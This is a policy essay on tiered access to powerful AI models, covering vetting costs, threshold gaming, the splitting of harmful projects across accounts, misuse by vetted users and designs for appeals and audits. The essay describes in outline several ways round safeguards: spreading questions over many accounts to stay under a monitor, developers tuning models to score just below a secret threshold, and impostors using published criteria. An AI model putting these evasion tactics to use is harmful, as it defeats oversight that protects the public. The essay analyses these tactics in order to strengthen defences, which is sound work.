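Vetting, like defence certification, has fixed costs. For the tier that covers attack testing, Anthropic requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. An in-house testing team must also show that its company has a serious security programme, using a recognised certificate, the security section of an annual report, or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. A large bank probably has all of these already.

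If meeting the requirements costs $60,000, a firm with three testers pays $20,000 per tester, while an organisation that fills all 75 places in the tier pays $800 per tester.

The lowest tier is much easier to enter. Even the higher tier is probably far cheaper than Pentagon certification, because applicants attest to their own security controls. But defence contractors' self-assessments were weak evidence of their security. If criminals steal a member's account and do serious damage, Anthropic may start requiring outside audits, which would raise the fixed cost.

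Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published approval rates by applicant size. If firms with fewer than ten employees applied and were approved at about the same rates as larger firms with similar skills, and waited about as long, the cost of vetting wouldn't be keeping them out.

### Developers and applicants will aim for the convenient side of a line

Nvidia slowed its chips slightly to avoid a large loss of sales. A developer whose model is near the US government's cyber threshold may face a similar choice, since a slightly lower score could save it weeks of review. The threshold's secrecy makes it harder, but not impossible, to stay just below it deliberately.

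No case of a developer tuning a model to score just below the threshold has become public. That is weak evidence that none has done it, because outsiders know neither the threshold nor the scores. The government could check by testing models on similar tasks that the developers haven't seen. If models with official scores just below the threshold did no better than expected on the new tasks, developers probably weren't tuning them to the test.

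Applicants to the companies' tiers have a simpler opportunity, because they can describe their work to fit a lower tier. Anthropic's lowest cybersecurity tier covers checking whether a flaw is real, while writing exploits belongs to a tier that individuals can't join. A working exploit is often the best proof that a flaw is real, so an independent researcher has good reason to describe exploit-writing as checking, and may be doing so honestly.

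### Harmless answers will add up across accounts

An AI model can both supply the pieces of a dangerous project and combine them, so aggregation should be a bigger problem than it was with paper documents. The company can watch for aggregation only in the records it keeps and can link.

Suppose a monitor flags any account that asks 20 related questions in a month, and a harmful project needs 500 answers. One person asking 19 questions a month would need more than two years. A group with 27 accounts could finish in a month without triggering the monitor.

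Anthropic says that large operations to copy AI models, known as distillation, often use thousands of fake accounts. In September, it made one known technique harder by no longer letting new developer accounts edit earlier parts of a conversation and still keep the model's record of its own reasoning. Distillers want a model's general skills, whereas someone planning an attack may need only a few answers, so the distillers' methods may not carry over completely. But they show that motivated users can obtain many accounts.

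Privacy protections can make detection harder. Under Anthropic's planned system for storing records on customers' own infrastructure, customers will do any human review by default. This may make it harder to notice a project that several customers have divided among themselves.

Skilled testers could check this prediction by attempting a forbidden project using only permitted questions, spread across many accounts at several companies. The prediction would look wrong if they got no further than they could with a search engine and an open-weight model.

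### Some vetted users will misuse their access

A stolen login can do as much damage as a disloyal team member, and both become more likely as companies give more people access. Limiting the size of each team helps less than it seems to. If 1,000 organisations each had 75 users, and 1 user in 100,000 caused serious harm each year, the chance of at least one case in a year would be about 53 percent.

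One failure has already happened. In April, a group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, partly because one of them was a contractor for Anthropic (Fortune 2026, citing Bloomberg). The group guessed where to find the model using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for attacks, and still had access when the story came out.

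The contractor wasn't a vetted defender, so the incident was a failure of controls on staff and supplier access more than of a tier. It still shows that the power to cut off a user doesn't help until the company notices the problem. The incident also happened when only about 50 outside organisations were supposed to have the model, and the companies have since opened their programmes to many more.

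To refute the prediction, independent reviewers would have to look for misuse and not find it. If 100,000 people had access for three years, the rate above would produce three serious cases on average, with only a 5 percent chance of none. Finding none would suggest that the true rate was lower, but only if the reviewers had examined the companies' logs properly.

### Three designs for tiered access

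Wybitul would match users' credentials to categories of output. Differential access, a strategy researchers proposed in 2025, aims to give cyber defenders an advantage over attackers. It promotes wide access to low-risk capabilities, manages access to riskier ones and limits the most dangerous to a few selected defenders. Toh and Jain would instead sort whole AI systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work, and have an independent body set the rules.

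| Predicted failure | Wybitul | Differential access | Toh and Jain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-restriction | Reduces it for verified specialists | Reduces it for selected defenders | Probably increases it for the best models |
| Slow lowering | Leaves it | Favours wider access once open models catch up | Rewards new safety evidence but sets no time limit |
| High costs for small applicants | Reduces them through third-party checks | Reduces them through incentives and services | Leaves them |
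| Threshold gaming | Leaves it | Leaves it | Makes it harder |
| Aggregation | Stops some pieces | Relies on monitoring | Relies on identity and usage records |
| Misuse by vetted users | Relies on logs | Limits numbers and monitors use | Relies on logs and withdrawal of access |

Wybitul's design would help a virologist most. The system refuses unverified users outright only when it places an answer in a restricted category with high confidence. In borderline cases, the model answers and the company keeps extra records for later review. But in the first version, the company asks for confirmation from an institution, which an independent researcher may not have.

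Wybitul also argues that the design would stop unauthorised users from splitting a harmful request into ordinary technical questions. This would work only if those questions fell into a restricted category. The design would not stop a harmful project that needs only standard programming and textbook chemistry.

Differential access starts from the question of whom a developer should actively help. A hospital with a weak security team might not use a powerful model even if it had permission to. The strategy therefore includes incentives for firms that build defensive products, and a service in which a few trusted operators test other organisations' systems. Anthropic's use of Mythos inside its code-scanning product follows similar reasoning.

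The strategy generally requires users to have more mature security as a model becomes more capable. This is sensible, because a careless user may let an attacker in. But it gives the best tools to organisations that are already good at defence, and leaves everyone else dependent on what those organisations choose to share or sell.

Toh and Jain score a system on its capability, its autonomy, the harm it could do in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest score sets the tier. A fairly weak model that acted on its own for long periods could therefore go into the frontier tier, and a developer couldn't avoid that tier by calling its product educational.

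This makes gaming harder but multiplies caution. Suppose a system belongs in the lowest tier on all four measures, and each measure has a 10 percent chance of wrongly putting it higher. If the errors are independent, the chance that the system ends up too high is:

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

The errors would probably overlap in practice, which would lower the figure, but taking the highest score always pushes mistakes in the same direction.

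Toh and Jain's design has a bigger problem with the most capable models, which it reserves for vetted organisations and purposes. It would have kept the public from using Fable 5, even though the vast majority of sessions in Anthropic's early data never triggered the filters. They have a better case for keeping those models' weights private, since no filter can protect a copy on someone else's computer. They accept that some developers will publish weights anyway and that some weights will leak.

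### Fewer tiers, published criteria and expiry dates

Britain's three classification levels were easier to learn than the six they replaced, and Anthropic's three cybersecurity tiers are few enough for an applicant to compare. But an organisation may have one of these tiers or none, and may or may not also be approved for the biology programme, so there are already eight possible combinations of access.

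Merged tiers would fit their users less well. If Anthropic combined its two lower cybersecurity tiers, it would have to demand background checks from volunteers who maintain free software or give exploit-writing tools to people who had proved little more than their identity. Neither seems worth the simplification. Companies would do better to keep their current tiers and resist adding grades inside them, as OpenAI has done within Daybreak Red.

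Wybitul recommends published criteria because they let honest applicants prepare, but impostors can use them the same way. A criminal group could learn from Anthropic's rules exactly what a small testing firm has to show and, with patience, arrange all of it. Anthropic reduces the risk by preferring evidence it can check independently, such as a listing in a public registry. Companies should publish what applicants must prove but not how reviewers detect fraud.

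An expiry date would end a restriction after, say, six months unless the company renewed it and gave a reason, so the burden would fall on whoever wanted to keep the restriction. But capabilities don't become safer with age, and if a restriction lapses because a rival offers the same capability, the least careful developer in effect decides what everybody may use. That objection is strong for biological weapons, where even one more source of help could be dangerous. Low-risk security work would be a good place to start, because the objection is weak when several cheap models can already find the same flaws.

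### Appeals, shared verification and audits

Fast appeals would help people who have no other way to correct a mistake, but a large company couldn't have staff review every disputed block. A company that handled a billion requests a month and wrongly blocked 1 percent would make 10 million mistakes a month. If 1 in 100 led to an appeal that took 20 minutes to review, the company would need about 200 full-time reviewers. Attackers could also appeal, and they would learn the filter's limits from detailed replies.

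Rejected applications are a better use of reviewers' time than individual blocks. There are far fewer of them, and a wrong decision can keep someone out for months. A small outside panel with a two-week deadline could hear these cases without explaining the filters. For individual blocks, the company can look for patterns in the complaints and correct the filter for everyone. Anthropic says it uses members' reports of wrong blocks to refine its safeguards.

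Small applicants would also benefit if one trusted body checked them on behalf of several AI companies. At present, approval doesn't carry over even between two Anthropic accounts held by the same business. If a full check costs a firm $5,000 in staff time, applying to five companies costs $25,000. With a shared check and $200 of paperwork for each company, the cost would fall to $6,000.

With a shared check, one mistake also affects all five companies. An impostor who fooled the body could gain access at every company, and a firm that it wrongly rejected would have none of the five left to apply to. The companies could reduce both risks by sharing the verified evidence but making their own decisions. This would save less money, because each company would still need reviewers.

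Audits would have to count both harmless requests that were blocked and harmful ones that got through. If auditors look only for dangerous answers, a company can improve its results by blocking more. Auditors can measure wrong blocks by random sampling. If 99 percent of blocked requests are harmless, experts who read 1,000 of them at random can estimate that share to within about 0.6 percentage points. Random sampling doesn't work for missed attacks because they are much rarer. If 1 in a million of the requests that pass the filter is harmful, a sample of 10,000 has only a 1 percent chance of containing one. Auditors would have to send their own test attacks instead.

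The main difficulties are that auditors would need to read private requests and that experts will sometimes disagree about which requests are dangerous. Auditors could ask customers to volunteer their blocked requests, though volunteers may not be typical. They could also publish how often the experts disagreed. Even a rough result would be useful if it covered each field separately. For example, if auditors published the rate of wrong blocks for toxicologists, rival companies could try to achieve a lower one.
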